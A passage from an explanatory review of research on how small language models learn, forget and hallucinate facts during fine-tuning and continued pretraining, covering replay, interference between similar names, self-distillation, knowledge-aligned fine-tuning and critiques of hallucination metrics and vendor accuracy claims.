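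Zucchet and colleagues did not run this recovery test, so some of the facts their model appeared to lose may have been inaccessible rather than erased. Its performance on people it had learned about earlier sometimes improved again without any replay, which fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation. In Zheng's experiments, freezing the lower layers during the new training raised accuracy on earlier material from 11% to 44%, twice the best result from other methods that used no stored data.

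### Choosing what to train on, and when

Showing the model some people much more often than others could save training time by shortening the plateau. The model sees the frequent people again sooner and builds its attention patterns earlier, and those patterns then work for everyone else. But the rare people take longer to learn, and too much repetition leads to overfitting, where the model learns the repeated examples at the expense of the rest. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the i-th person proportional to i^(−α) and found that the plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8.

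A warm-up schedule, which trains the model first on a small group of people and then on everybody equally, avoids most of this trade-off. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, it reached 94.92% accuracy. A model that spent all 16,000 steps on just 83,000 of the people got 97.72% of their attributes right, but only 63.26% across all 128,000. The warm-up matters most when training from scratch, since an existing model already has working recall circuits.

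Replay matters more for a company adapting an existing model. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why it works. Without replay, training moves the weights towards a state that depends only on the new data. A penalty for changing important weights slows this down but leaves the final state almost the same. Replay changes the final state because the model still has to predict old facts.

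Their tests on biographies, with models of 160 million and 500 million parameters, supported this. Replay helped even when it made up only 10% of the data. For the same amount of replay, using one biography of every person from the earlier training data worked better than using two biographies of half of them.

The original training data is often unavailable, but the model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, nearly eliminated forgetting in a 205-million-parameter model by keeping its predictions stable on text it had generated. They measured forgetting by the loss on general text, which could stay low even if the model lost many rare facts. Wang and colleagues tested individual facts. With their best form of generated replay, the 160-million-parameter model reproduced only about 34% of the old facts exactly.

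The order of the data also matters. When Dang and colleagues put familiar facts in the last fifth of training, accuracy on familiar people came close to that of a model trained on familiar facts alone. Shuffling the same facts in with the new ones worked less well.

*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed amounts of replay on real text, using legal and German documents, and found that more replay reduced both forgetting and learning. The paper's method instead decides the amount during training. It scores each old passage by how much the model's loss on it has risen since the start, and each new passage by how far the loss is above that of a model already specialised in the subject. The model being trained then learns from the passages with the highest scores. On legal text, Qwen3.5-9B learned as much as with 10% fixed replay, but its loss on general text rose by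 0.031 instead of 0.075. The method requires training the specialised model first.

### From invented people to real corpora

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had earlier studied how models gain and lose facts in more realistic training. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model with versions of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the ordinary text. Each passage raised the probability the model assigned to the facts in it, but this gain faded over the following steps. The share of the gain that remained fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubled.

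The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model, but a model that had already read 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had read 170 billion. Exact repeats had a larger immediate effect than paraphrases, but that effect faded faster. Smaller batches (128 sequences instead of 2,048) also sped up forgetting.

Chang and colleagues proposed that a model accumulates knowledge of a fact only if the fact reappears in training before the gain from its last appearance has faded. If it appears less often, longer training will not help. Gu and colleagues found a similar frequency threshold but attributed it to competition for the model's capacity rather than to fading.

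Forgetting was much milder in OLMo than in the biography model. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to the smaller change in the training data. Chang and colleagues replaced only part of a batch every 100 steps, so the rest of the training text acted as replay. Training only on a company's own documents is closer to Zucchet's experiment.

The collapse also happens with real text. Wang and colleagues trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on a billion tokens of legal documents. Without replay, both scored between 22% and 24% on the non-legal questions in MMLU, no better than guessing among the four options. With generated replay, they scored 40% and 42%, and also did better on the legal questions. Some of the difference may be because the models trained without replay became less able to handle the exam format. The damage can also be much milder. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned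 a 1.5-billion-parameter model on new facts, its accuracy on facts it had already learned fell by about 15 percentage points.

Small models in use may have less spare capacity than the biography model, which was trained on at most 24 tokens per parameter. Marek and colleagues note that some have been trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. When the researchers trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens of mostly English text per parameter, it could not improve its Spanish without losing some of its English, even with replay.

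The evidence for the three phases in ordinary pretraining is only indirect. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy threshold on the tasks in much the same order, with copying first and simple world knowledge later. But the checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, too far apart to show whether a particular set of facts had its own plateau.

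The link between knowledge and hallucination is even harder to test on real documents, because nobody can calculate how strongly a model should favour one answer about a person it has not seen. When attributes are invented independently of names, any strong preference about such a person is a mistake. But a real person's name often gives some information about their birthplace, so a model may be right to favour one country over another.

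## What new facts do to old ones in a 1.5-billion-parameter model

One way around the uncertainty of real data is to test which facts a model can already recall before training it further. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this that later researchers have reused. Its exact figures are dated because they come from a version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, but the same effect has since appeared in newer and smaller models.

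### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman and colleagues put each question to the model many times, with different worked examples in front of it, and sorted the facts into four groups:

- **Highly known:** the model's most likely answer is always right.
- **Maybe known:** its most likely answer is sometimes right.
- **Weakly known:** its most likely answer is never right, but the right one sometimes appears when a program picks the words at random according to their probabilities.
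- **Unknown:** the right answer never appears.

The last group can include facts that the model has encoded but cannot recall.

They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and they did little harm while it had learned only a few. As it learned more of them, its errors on other questions rose roughly in proportion. Accuracy on test questions fell by up to 14 percentage points, and by up to 6 points on types of fact not in the training data.

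Stopping training early and removing the unknown facts beforehand both worked. But these remedies keep the model from learning the new facts, so they don't help a company that wants to teach it those facts.

### Eight thousand new facts and a 15-point loss

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used four types of short questions built from Wikipedia data: which country a place is in, the capital of a place, the language of a creative work, and a work's country of origin. The training set contained 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. They tested old knowledge on a separate set of highly known facts left out of training.

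In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then began to learn the new facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%. The fall stopped once the model had learned nearly all the new facts. When the researchers trained the model on known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed near 96%, so neither the question format nor the fine-tuning itself caused the drop.

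Somewhat larger models lost slightly less. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B ended at 85 to 86% with new facts in the training data and at 95 to 97% without them.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model recalled less reliably. On "maybe known" facts, the 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped from about 64% to 43%. This matters for specialised subjects, where a small model can probably recall fewer facts reliably than unreliably. However, leaving out the new facts also did harm. After training on highly known facts only, the model's accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 16% to 5%, lower than after training that included the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that training on easy questions makes the model worse at recalling weakly known facts.

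### Three explanations and what each predicts

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for the loss.

The first possible explanation is learned guessing. Every training example rewards the model for giving an answer, even when it has no basis for that answer. The model may therefore learn to produce plausible answers without using what it has stored. If so, any unfamiliar facts should do about the same damage, regardless of the names in them.

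The second is a lack of capacity. If the weights are nearly full, new facts have to displace old ones. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of all kinds.

The third is interference, which predicts selective damage, mostly to old facts about things whose names the model represents much like the new ones.

The explanations can all be true together. Telling them apart requires changing the names without changing anything else, which real data does not allow.

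### A million invented places

The researchers therefore invented places and assigned each to a real country at random. They made some names by splitting real place names into tokens and recombining them, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena. Other places got random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question was always which country the place was in. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million.

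The model learned every new fact, whether the places had name-like names or identifiers, and still answered at least 90% of the familiar training questions correctly. Its accuracy on real places that were not in the training data fell by 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but by 0 to 4 points at every scale with identifiers.

Learned guessing alone would not explain this difference, because both versions rewarded the model equally often for answering about unfamiliar things. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or with codes also changed little. With a million places that had name-like labels, the loss was 38 to 41 points regardless of the type of answer.

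A shortage of capacity does not fit the results either. Choosing among roughly 195 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million answers contain about 7.6 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the highest capacity Allen-Zhu and Li measured, this model could hold about 3 billion bits, and the new facts would take up about 0.25% of that. Pretraining had already used an unknown share of the capacity, but if the model had been nearly full, the identifiers should have displaced old facts too, because their answers contained just as much information.

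The team also tested intermediate names, which they made by taking 10,000 recombined names and replacing one or two tokens in each with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for each kind of name and its vectors for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors with unrelated directions.

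| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known places, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Recombined name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Recombined name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rose with each increase in similarity. This is better evidence for interference than a comparison of the two extremes alone, which might have differed in some other way.

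The experiment tested only one type of question and used invented names, and Gekhman and colleagues warn that models may treat invented facts differently from real ones. Still, the 15-point loss in the earlier experiment came from real facts, and interference best explains both results.

### How Milan ends up in Greece

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified memory, much like the key-value lookup in a feed-forward layer. Each place x has a key, the vector k_x, and each country y has an answer vector, u_y. The memory is a single matrix W, made by adding up one product for every stored fact:

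W = Σ u_answer k_xᵀ

To find out where Milan is, the model multiplies W by Milan's key and compares the result with each country's vector. This gives every country a score,

s_y(Milan) = u_yᵀ W k_Milan

and the country with the highest score is the answer. The fact survives as long as Italy's score is the highest.

Now suppose the model takes one training step on "Bergadena is in Greece". The step adds this to the memory:

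ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The score of any country y for Milan then changes by

η ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

The angle brackets denote the dot product of two vectors, which is a single number. The first part depends only on the countries. The second is the overlap between the two places' keys. If all keys have length one, the change in a country's score for Milan is the change for Bergadena multiplied by this overlap. Suppose the step raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1, and the overlap is 0.7. Greece's score for Milan then rises by 0.7. If Italy was ahead by only 0.5 and its score has not changed, the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.02, Greece's score for Milan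 would rise by only 0.02, and the model would still place Milan in Italy.

A million new places push Milan's scores in many directions, and the pushes partly cancel. For a known place h, Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting as

Pr(forget h) ≈ g( m_h / (η √(S_h/d)) )

where g is a function that falls as its input rises. The margin m_h is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, and d is the length of the vectors. S_h is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with h. Forgetting should thus increase with more new facts, more similar names and a higher learning rate, and decrease with a larger margin. The last prediction fits the heavier losses among "maybe known" facts, whose right answers presumably had smaller leads.

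The formula is useful for ranking conditions, and Kaplan and colleagues use it only for that, but it fails when the measured similarities are entered directly. Ten thousand recombined names with an average similarity of 0.71 give an S_h of at least 5,000. A million identifiers at 0.45 give at least 200,000, so they should cause far more forgetting, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names.

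This is likely because much of the 0.45 comes from a component shared by all the model's vectors. The invented places were spread evenly over the countries, so pushes through that component would largely cancel. Only the more specific resemblance between two place names would then do damage. The formula also treats the keys as fixed, but they moved in the real model. While the model learned the question format, its vectors for known places turned away from their original directions by about 0.05 (one minus the cosine similarity). This rose to 0.11 with name-like places but stayed at 0.05 with identifiers.

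Specialised collections may be especially exposed to this kind of damage because they contain many similar names. The names of many antibody drugs end in "-mab", and successive versions of a product often differ by a single digit. This is an inference from the experiments with places, and none of these researchers tested it on medical or technical documents. If it is right, new facts are most likely to damage what the model already knows about the same subject. A test of general knowledge could miss this damage completely, so a company adding facts about new drugs should also test the model on older ones.

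### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

If the goal is only to teach a style or format, freezing part of the model works well. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned to answer questions in the right format but learned only 1% of the new facts. Its accuracy on held-out old facts stayed at 93%. Training only the feed-forward layers did as much harm as training the whole model.

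The researchers also trained smaller groups of weights. Groups that could absorb more new facts generally made the model lose more old ones, so the result is not specific to attention. For example, training just the output matrices of the feed-forward layers taught the model 9% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 92%. It is unclear how far the attention-only result applies to larger models. In an appendix on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues write that restricting training to the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, and that they had to train only one type of attention matrix. Their table for the 1.5-billion-parameter model does not show this problem.

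Self-distillation, by contrast, lets the model learn. The researchers first train it for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and save a frozen copy called the teacher. They then train on known and new facts together, with an added penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × distance from the teacher's predictions

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It covers every answer to which the teacher assigned some probability, so the model has to keep its old ranking of the alternatives while it learns the new answer.

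| Training on known and new facts | New facts learned | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no protection | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA adapter, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

With self-distillation, accuracy on old facts fell about 2 points from its peak of 93%, instead of 15. On the two larger models, self-distillation kept this accuracy at about 95%, close to the level without any new facts.

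The better of two LoRA adapters prevented only 5 points of the 15-point loss, although adapters have a reputation for protecting what a model already knows. Penalties on changes to the weights did no better. Such a penalty limits the size of a change, whichever stored facts it affects, and a small change in the wrong direction is enough to alter one, such as the fact about Milan.

The penalty works by keeping the likely alternatives stable. In the test with 10,000 invented places, limiting the penalty to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position reduced forgetting of real places from about 10 points to 3. With 76 random tokens, forgetting stayed at about 10 points.

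Self-distillation probably leaves new facts less secure than the accuracy figures suggest. With λ = 1 and no temperature (a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities), the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and complete certainty about the new answer. If the teacher gave the new answer almost no probability, the trained model would give it about 50%. That would make it the top answer, and accuracy scores count only the top answer. But picking words at random according to their probabilities would still often produce the old guess, and a filter for low-confidence answers might reject the new fact. Kaplan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which changes the exact balance but still leaves a compromise between the teacher's probabilities and certainty about the new answer.

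They also tried the remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions in which facts appear only incidentally. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below its peak, but only 2.6 points below its starting level. The drop from the peak was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The factual test had only 229 questions, so the two remedies differed by about two answers. In ratings by another model, the answers after self-distillation were about as good as those after ordinary fine-tuning, and those after attention-only training were slightly worse.

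### Similar names and similar questions

Dang and colleagues, who found that learning new facts weakens attention to the names in a question, studied another kind of similarity. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on reasoning questions about unfamiliar people, such as whether someone's birth year was odd. They then tested it on variants of the same questions about people it already knew.

| Questions used in the test | Fall in accuracy |
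|---|---|
| Same as in training | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, nearly the same words | 18.8% |
| Different meaning, similar words | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different words | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different words | 5.9% |

The damage depended much more on a question's wording than on its meaning. A question that used almost the same words as the original but asked whether the birth year was even was riskier than a rephrased version of the original question.

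This is compatible with Kaplan's results because Kaplan and colleagues changed the names and kept the wording fixed, while Dang and colleagues changed the wording and drew all their names from the same lists. Similar names or similar wording could each lead a model to make errors when it learns new facts.

Kaplan's results give another reason to doubt that weaker attention to names is the underlying cause, because the model forgot just as much when the researchers froze its attention weights. Attention patterns can still shift when those weights are frozen, since they also depend on vectors that the feed-forward layers help to produce. New facts may distort the vectors for names, and weaker attention to names may be one of the results.

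Dang and colleagues replaced some of the familiar facts of one type in the training data, such as people's universities, with unfamiliar ones. Accuracy declined gradually at first as long as other familiar facts of that type remained. When they removed all the familiar facts of that type, leaving only new ones, accuracy fell steeply even with a small number of new facts. A company's questions about its own products are likely to resemble the second case, with no familiar facts among them.

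The problem also occurs in continued pretraining and in larger models. When Dang and colleagues continued pretraining on text made from the same questions, a short run did fairly mild damage. With smaller batches, and so many more updates, learning new people's birth years cut accuracy on the birth years of familiar people from 42% to 2%. In fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B lost 81% of its accuracy on the affected type of question, compared with roughly half for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The training settings differed, so this does not show that larger models are more fragile, but size gave no obvious protection.

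### Training only on what the model knows

Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors about facts the model already knew, so their test cannot show whether the model also becomes more willing to guess about things it never knew. Learned guessing could therefore be a major cause of hallucination in the broader sense even if it contributes little to forgetting.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, studied this side of the problem with Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. They took 3,468 ordinary instruction examples and removed from the answers whatever the model did not know, which they call knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

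1. A larger model splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
2. The small model answers each question twice, from its weights alone.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it.
4. The larger model rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

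For Qwen 3 4B, 79% of the factual claims passed. The team then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. They compared Recall Rewrite with an earlier method that removes claims the model assigns a low probability. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from their other figures.

| Fine-tuning data | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
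|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones. Much of the improvement came from the model declining to write about half the people. In each biography it did write, the model made about ten supported claims, the same as before, and eight unsupported ones instead of 18. Even this comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the model mostly declined to describe people about whom the ordinary model hallucinated.

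The simpler method looks better for some uses because it removed about a third of the unsupported claims and hardly any supported ones. The choice depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer. Recall Rewrite also refused more questions it could have answered, a problem related to training models to abstain.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the model learns to guess. Becker and colleagues made three versions of the training data with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, changing only which factual claims they kept in the other answers. When the model already knew all of those claims, it declined 214 of the 500 biographies. When half were unknown, it declined 13, and when all were unknown, 4. The refusals had almost no effect once the other answers taught the model to state things it did not know. Answers averaged 16.5 claims in the version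 with only known claims and 12.6 in the version with only unknown ones, but this difference seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Interference and learned guessing therefore probably cause different errors in the same fine-tuned model. Self-distillation reduces interference, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether it also reduces guessing.

Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning can keep doubtful claims in the training data instead of deleting them all. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps poorly supported claims and penalises the model for being too confident about them.

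None of these methods for limiting guesses adds facts to a model. A company that wants its model to know a subject and avoid guessing would have to add the facts first, for example by continued pretraining, and then test which ones the model can recall before writing the fine-tuning examples. Becker and colleagues recommend continued pretraining or retrieval for adding knowledge, but they did not test adding knowledge and limiting guesses together.

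## Early claims that knowledge injection reduces hallucination

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups and companies claimed that giving a small model facts about a subject made it hallucinate less. Their models are now old, but their measures of hallucination are still used. Scores on some of these measures can improve without the answers becoming more accurate.

### Basketball facts for a seven-billion-parameter model

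In *HALO*, Elaraby, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried to teach BLOOM 7B, an open model from 2022, about the National Basketball Association (NBA). They took 1,121 people, teams and other subjects from Wikipedia and collected summaries of each, along with short statements from Wikidata such as "Nikola Jokic drafted by Denver Nuggets". This gave them 54,000 training texts, each labeled as a true fact. They trained the model on these by next-word prediction over 100 passes. Some versions learned the facts before general instructions, and others learned both together.

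For the test, GPT-4 wrote questions about 100 of the subjects, and the researchers kept 151. GPT-4 also wrote answers, but some were false, so the researchers did not use them for scoring. They relied instead on a program of their own, HaloCheck, which needs no correct answers:

1. The model answers the same question five times, picking its words at random according to their probabilities.
2. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, compares the sentences in each pair of answers.
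3. Each pair gets a score s between −1 (total contradiction) and 1 (full agreement).
4. HaloCheck averages the scores.

Five answers make ten pairs, so the result is

μ = (1/10) Σ s(Aᵢ, Aⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j.

HaloCheck assumes that a model will repeat the same answer if it knows a fact and give different answers if it is guessing. This often works. When asked when the French basketball league LNB Pro A was founded, BLOOM gave five different years between 1979 and 1998, at least four of which had to be wrong, and HaloCheck scored the answers at −0.91.

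But a model can also repeat a mistake. When asked when the 1958 NBA Finals took place, BLOOM answered "April 1-13" four times and "in April" once, but the series ran from March 29 to April 12. HaloCheck gave the answers a consistency score of 0.73. Elaraby and colleagues present this as a success because older programs had wrongly rated the answers as inconsistent. HaloCheck did measure the agreement correctly, but a user would still have got the wrong dates.

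### Better scores and better answers

Injecting facts raised the average HaloCheck score, and putting GPT-4's answer in the prompt raised it much further:

| Training of BLOOM 7B | Question alone | With GPT-4's short answer | With GPT-4's step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | −0.38 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Facts, then instructions | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Facts and instructions together | −0.12 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

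GPT-4 scored 0.72 on its own. After knowledge injection, BLOOM's answers still contradicted each other on average. The injected facts made almost no difference once the prompt included GPT-4's answer.

The last two columns also show a problem with the measure. Short answers from GPT-4 led to higher scores, but Elaraby and colleagues recommend step-by-step answers because they were more accurate in the examples. In one short answer, GPT-4 wrongly named the Boston Celtics as the 1958 champions, and BLOOM repeated the error every time. When GPT-4 worked step by step, it correctly named the St. Louis Hawks, and BLOOM gave the same answer.

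Knowledge injection did correct some answers. Before it, BLOOM sometimes named the New York Knicks as the 1952 champions and sometimes the Boston Celtics. After learning facts and instructions together, it correctly named the Minneapolis Lakers all five times. It also gave the Golden State Warriors' current arena as their home instead of their former one. This second improvement would hardly change the HaloCheck score, because the answers agreed with each other both before and after.

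Two annotators rated 500 sets of answers for how well the answers in each set agreed with each other and how true they were. HaloCheck's scores correlated at 0.82 with the agreement ratings and 0.67 with the truth ratings, so they accounted for about 45% of the variation in the truth ratings. The correlation with truth may be weaker within a single model, because two of the five versions rated had GPT-4's answers in the prompt, which probably made their answers both more consistent and more accurate. The ratings could have shown directly whether injection made BLOOM more truthful, but Elaraby and colleagues report only the correlations, not each version's average rating.

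They also tried asking GPT-4 for help only when the HaloCheck score was low. With a threshold of zero, the model with injected facts still needed help on about 65% of questions. Its wrong dates for the 1958 Finals scored 0.73, so they would not have triggered a request.

Later work measured how poorly agreement between samples detects repeated mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning. The paper tested an agreement-based detector on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to science questions. Given one wrong and one right answer, the detector picked out the wrong one 88% of the time when the model's errors varied between samples, but only 46% of the time when the errors were self-consistent, slightly worse than chance.

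Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. A second model can help catch self-consistent errors, because different models rarely make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Comparing scores before and after training is also difficult because fine-tuning can change how a confidence score relates to answer quality. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 combinations of model, task and score, though not HaloCheck. After fine-tuning, the scores became worse at ranking answers by quality in 112 cases and better in 104. Scores based on agreement tended to become too low for the quality of the answers. HaloCheck could therefore have understated the benefit of injection as easily as overstated it.

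### Facts in the prompt of a 560-million-parameter model

Martino, Iannelli and Truong (2023), in *Knowledge Injection to Counter Large Language Model (LLM) Hallucination*, use "knowledge injection" to mean adding facts to the prompt, which is closer to retrieval than to adding facts to a model's weights. They worked at Yext, a company that manages business information, and wanted a model to write replies to customer reviews. Their method looked up the shop's name, address, phone number and similar details in a database and put them in the prompt.

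They fine-tuned two versions of BLOOM-560M on about 35,000 reviews and replies written by people. One version saw only the review, and the other also saw the business details. Experts then counted the claims in each model's replies:

| Average per reply | Review only (64 replies) | With business details (78 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 0.61 | 1.86 |
| Incorrect claims | 0.23 | 0.19 |

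Martino and colleagues report 18% fewer incorrect claims with knowledge injection. However, based on the averages, each set of replies contained only about 15 incorrect claims, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The rise in correct claims is a clearer result, as the model made three times as many. The share of all claims that were incorrect fell from 27% to 9%.

These counts are closer to the truth than an agreement score because the experts checked claims against the database. But a claim counted as correct unless it was marked incorrect, so a false claim that the database did not contradict could pass. The small model's replies also got higher quality ratings than those of a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, but the larger model had not seen the business details.

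### Lamini's memory experts

Li, Consul and colleagues (2024) at Lamini, a startup that sold tools for customising language models, made a much stronger claim in *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They argue that models hallucinate because training stops too early. After a single pass through a very large collection, Llama 2 7B had a loss of about 1.75, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 17% for the correct next token. That may be enough to choose between similar words, but not to produce an exact date or product code. The researchers propose continuing to train on selected facts until the loss is close to zero.

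To show that this is possible, they trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on Llama 3 8B for 100 passes over the training data. In one version, they replaced the answers to the training questions with random 32-character strings. The loss fell close to zero for both real and random answers, and the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed mostly the same.

Their examples also show the limits of memorising selected facts. The question of whether men and women have the same number of ribs was not in the training data. The model trained on random strings answered it by citing an invented study saying that men have more, and the model trained on real answers also got it wrong.

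Training an entire large model for 100 passes would be extremely expensive. Li and colleagues estimate that it would take 350,000 processors about three months for a 400-billion-parameter model. Their cheaper design, Lamini-1, adds a bank of about a million small adapters, called memory experts, to an ordinary model:

1. An attention layer learns to choose a small group of experts for each question, for example 32. The company then freezes this selector and the original model.
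2. For each fact, training changes only the chosen experts, until the model gives the answer with almost no error.
3. When a user asks a question, the selector chooses the relevant experts, and the system combines them with the original model.

The bank can be very large because each question uses only a small part of it. With the selector frozen, the same question always goes to the same experts. But similar questions may share experts, so similar names could still interfere with each other. A reworded question might also go to different experts.

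Li and colleagues did not publish a test of either problem. Their graph for the memory experts shows only training loss. They recognise that a better test would reword the same facts, but give no results from one. They also estimate that two billion added parameters could hold at least a billion facts, but at 2 bits per parameter, the limit would be about 130 million facts of 30 bits each.

Lamini's accuracy figures come from its marketing. The company reported 100% accuracy for one customer sorting documents into 900 categories and 88% for another recommending items from a list of 50,000 products. Its best-known figure is 95% accuracy for a system that turned questions into database queries, compared with 50% for retrieval.

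According to Lamini's case study *How a Fortune 500 slashed hallucinations to create 94.7% accurate LLM agents*, the test behind that 95% had 19 questions. The system got five right at first and 18 (94.7%) at the end. Even on 19 entirely new questions, a score of 18 would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 74% to nearly 100%.

The developers had already seen these questions. Lamini's guide recommends giving examples from the test set to the model that writes the training data, then revising that data based on the test questions the system still gets wrong. A high score on the same 19 questions is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle others. It is also unclear whether the 50% for retrieval came from the same test.

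In 2025 the chip maker AMD hired Lamini's chief executive and several other employees. Neither she nor AMD said what this would mean for Lamini, according to CRN's *AMD Hires Team Behind Instinct-Boosting AI ISV Lamini*.

### Ordinary fine-tuning on Lamini's manual

In an experiment with Llama-2-7B, Porwal and colleagues used questions about Lamini's software but not Lamini's memory experts. GPT-4 graded 44% of the fine-tuned model's answers to the test questions as correct, 38% as correct with extra details, and 18% as wrong.

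Most test questions closely resembled one in the training data. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, test questions averaged 0.89 out of 1 against their nearest training question. The model's high score therefore mainly shows that it could reproduce answers it had seen. The model also wrote 86 words per answer on average, compared with 48 in the reference answers. GPT-4 graded each answer by comparing it with the reference, so it could have missed false statements among the extra details.

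The model did far worse when asked about individual functions and parameters. Porwal and colleagues report that it retrieved 0% of the uncommon names from their descriptions, but this figure is based on only the three names it had been able to describe. The request for a description did not mention Lamini, so a function called "improve" could have belonged to any software.

Only one of the 39 names, "filter_fn", reached the last test, which compared that function with a similar one from another company, H2O.ai. The model confirmed that both functions filter data, but when next asked whether they had any similarities, it answered that there were none.

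Porwal and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was small and that they tested only the smallest Llama-2 model. They also trained for just four passes, whereas Lamini used about 100. They give no score for the model before fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot show whether training increased or reduced hallucination. It does show that good answers to familiar questions are poor evidence that a model has learned the underlying facts. The experiment did not test memory experts, which might have done better.

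### Training data from a larger model

Companies often use a larger model to generate training examples for a smaller one. This could train the smaller model to guess, because the larger model's answers can draw on knowledge that the smaller one lacks. Wee and Baghdadi (2024) tested this hypothesis on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*.

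They asked both models questions from TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions. If a model's answer was correct, they kept the correct answer as a training example. If it was wrong, they replaced it with "I don't know". This gave them one training set based on what the 7B model knew and another based on what the 13B model knew. Neither set passed on the larger model's mistakes. They then fine-tuned the 7B model on each set for one to five passes and tested it on 17,524 new questions. These are the averages over the five training lengths:

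| Answers from the 7B model | Trained on its own set | Trained on the 13B model's set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,043 | 7,830 |
| Wrong | 704 | 1,491 |
| "I don't know" | 9,777 | 8,202 |

Wee and Baghdadi report that the number of wrong answers increased by 125% on average, with individual increases ranging from 44% to 234%. But the model also attempted about 1,570 more questions and got half of them right, so whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

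The experiment does not fully separate the effect of mismatched knowledge from a simpler cause. The 13B model knew more, so its training set contained fewer examples of "I don't know", and this alone could have made the 7B model less cautious. Becker and colleagues' later experiment avoids this problem by keeping the number of refusals fixed, and it supports the idea that mismatched data trains a model to guess.

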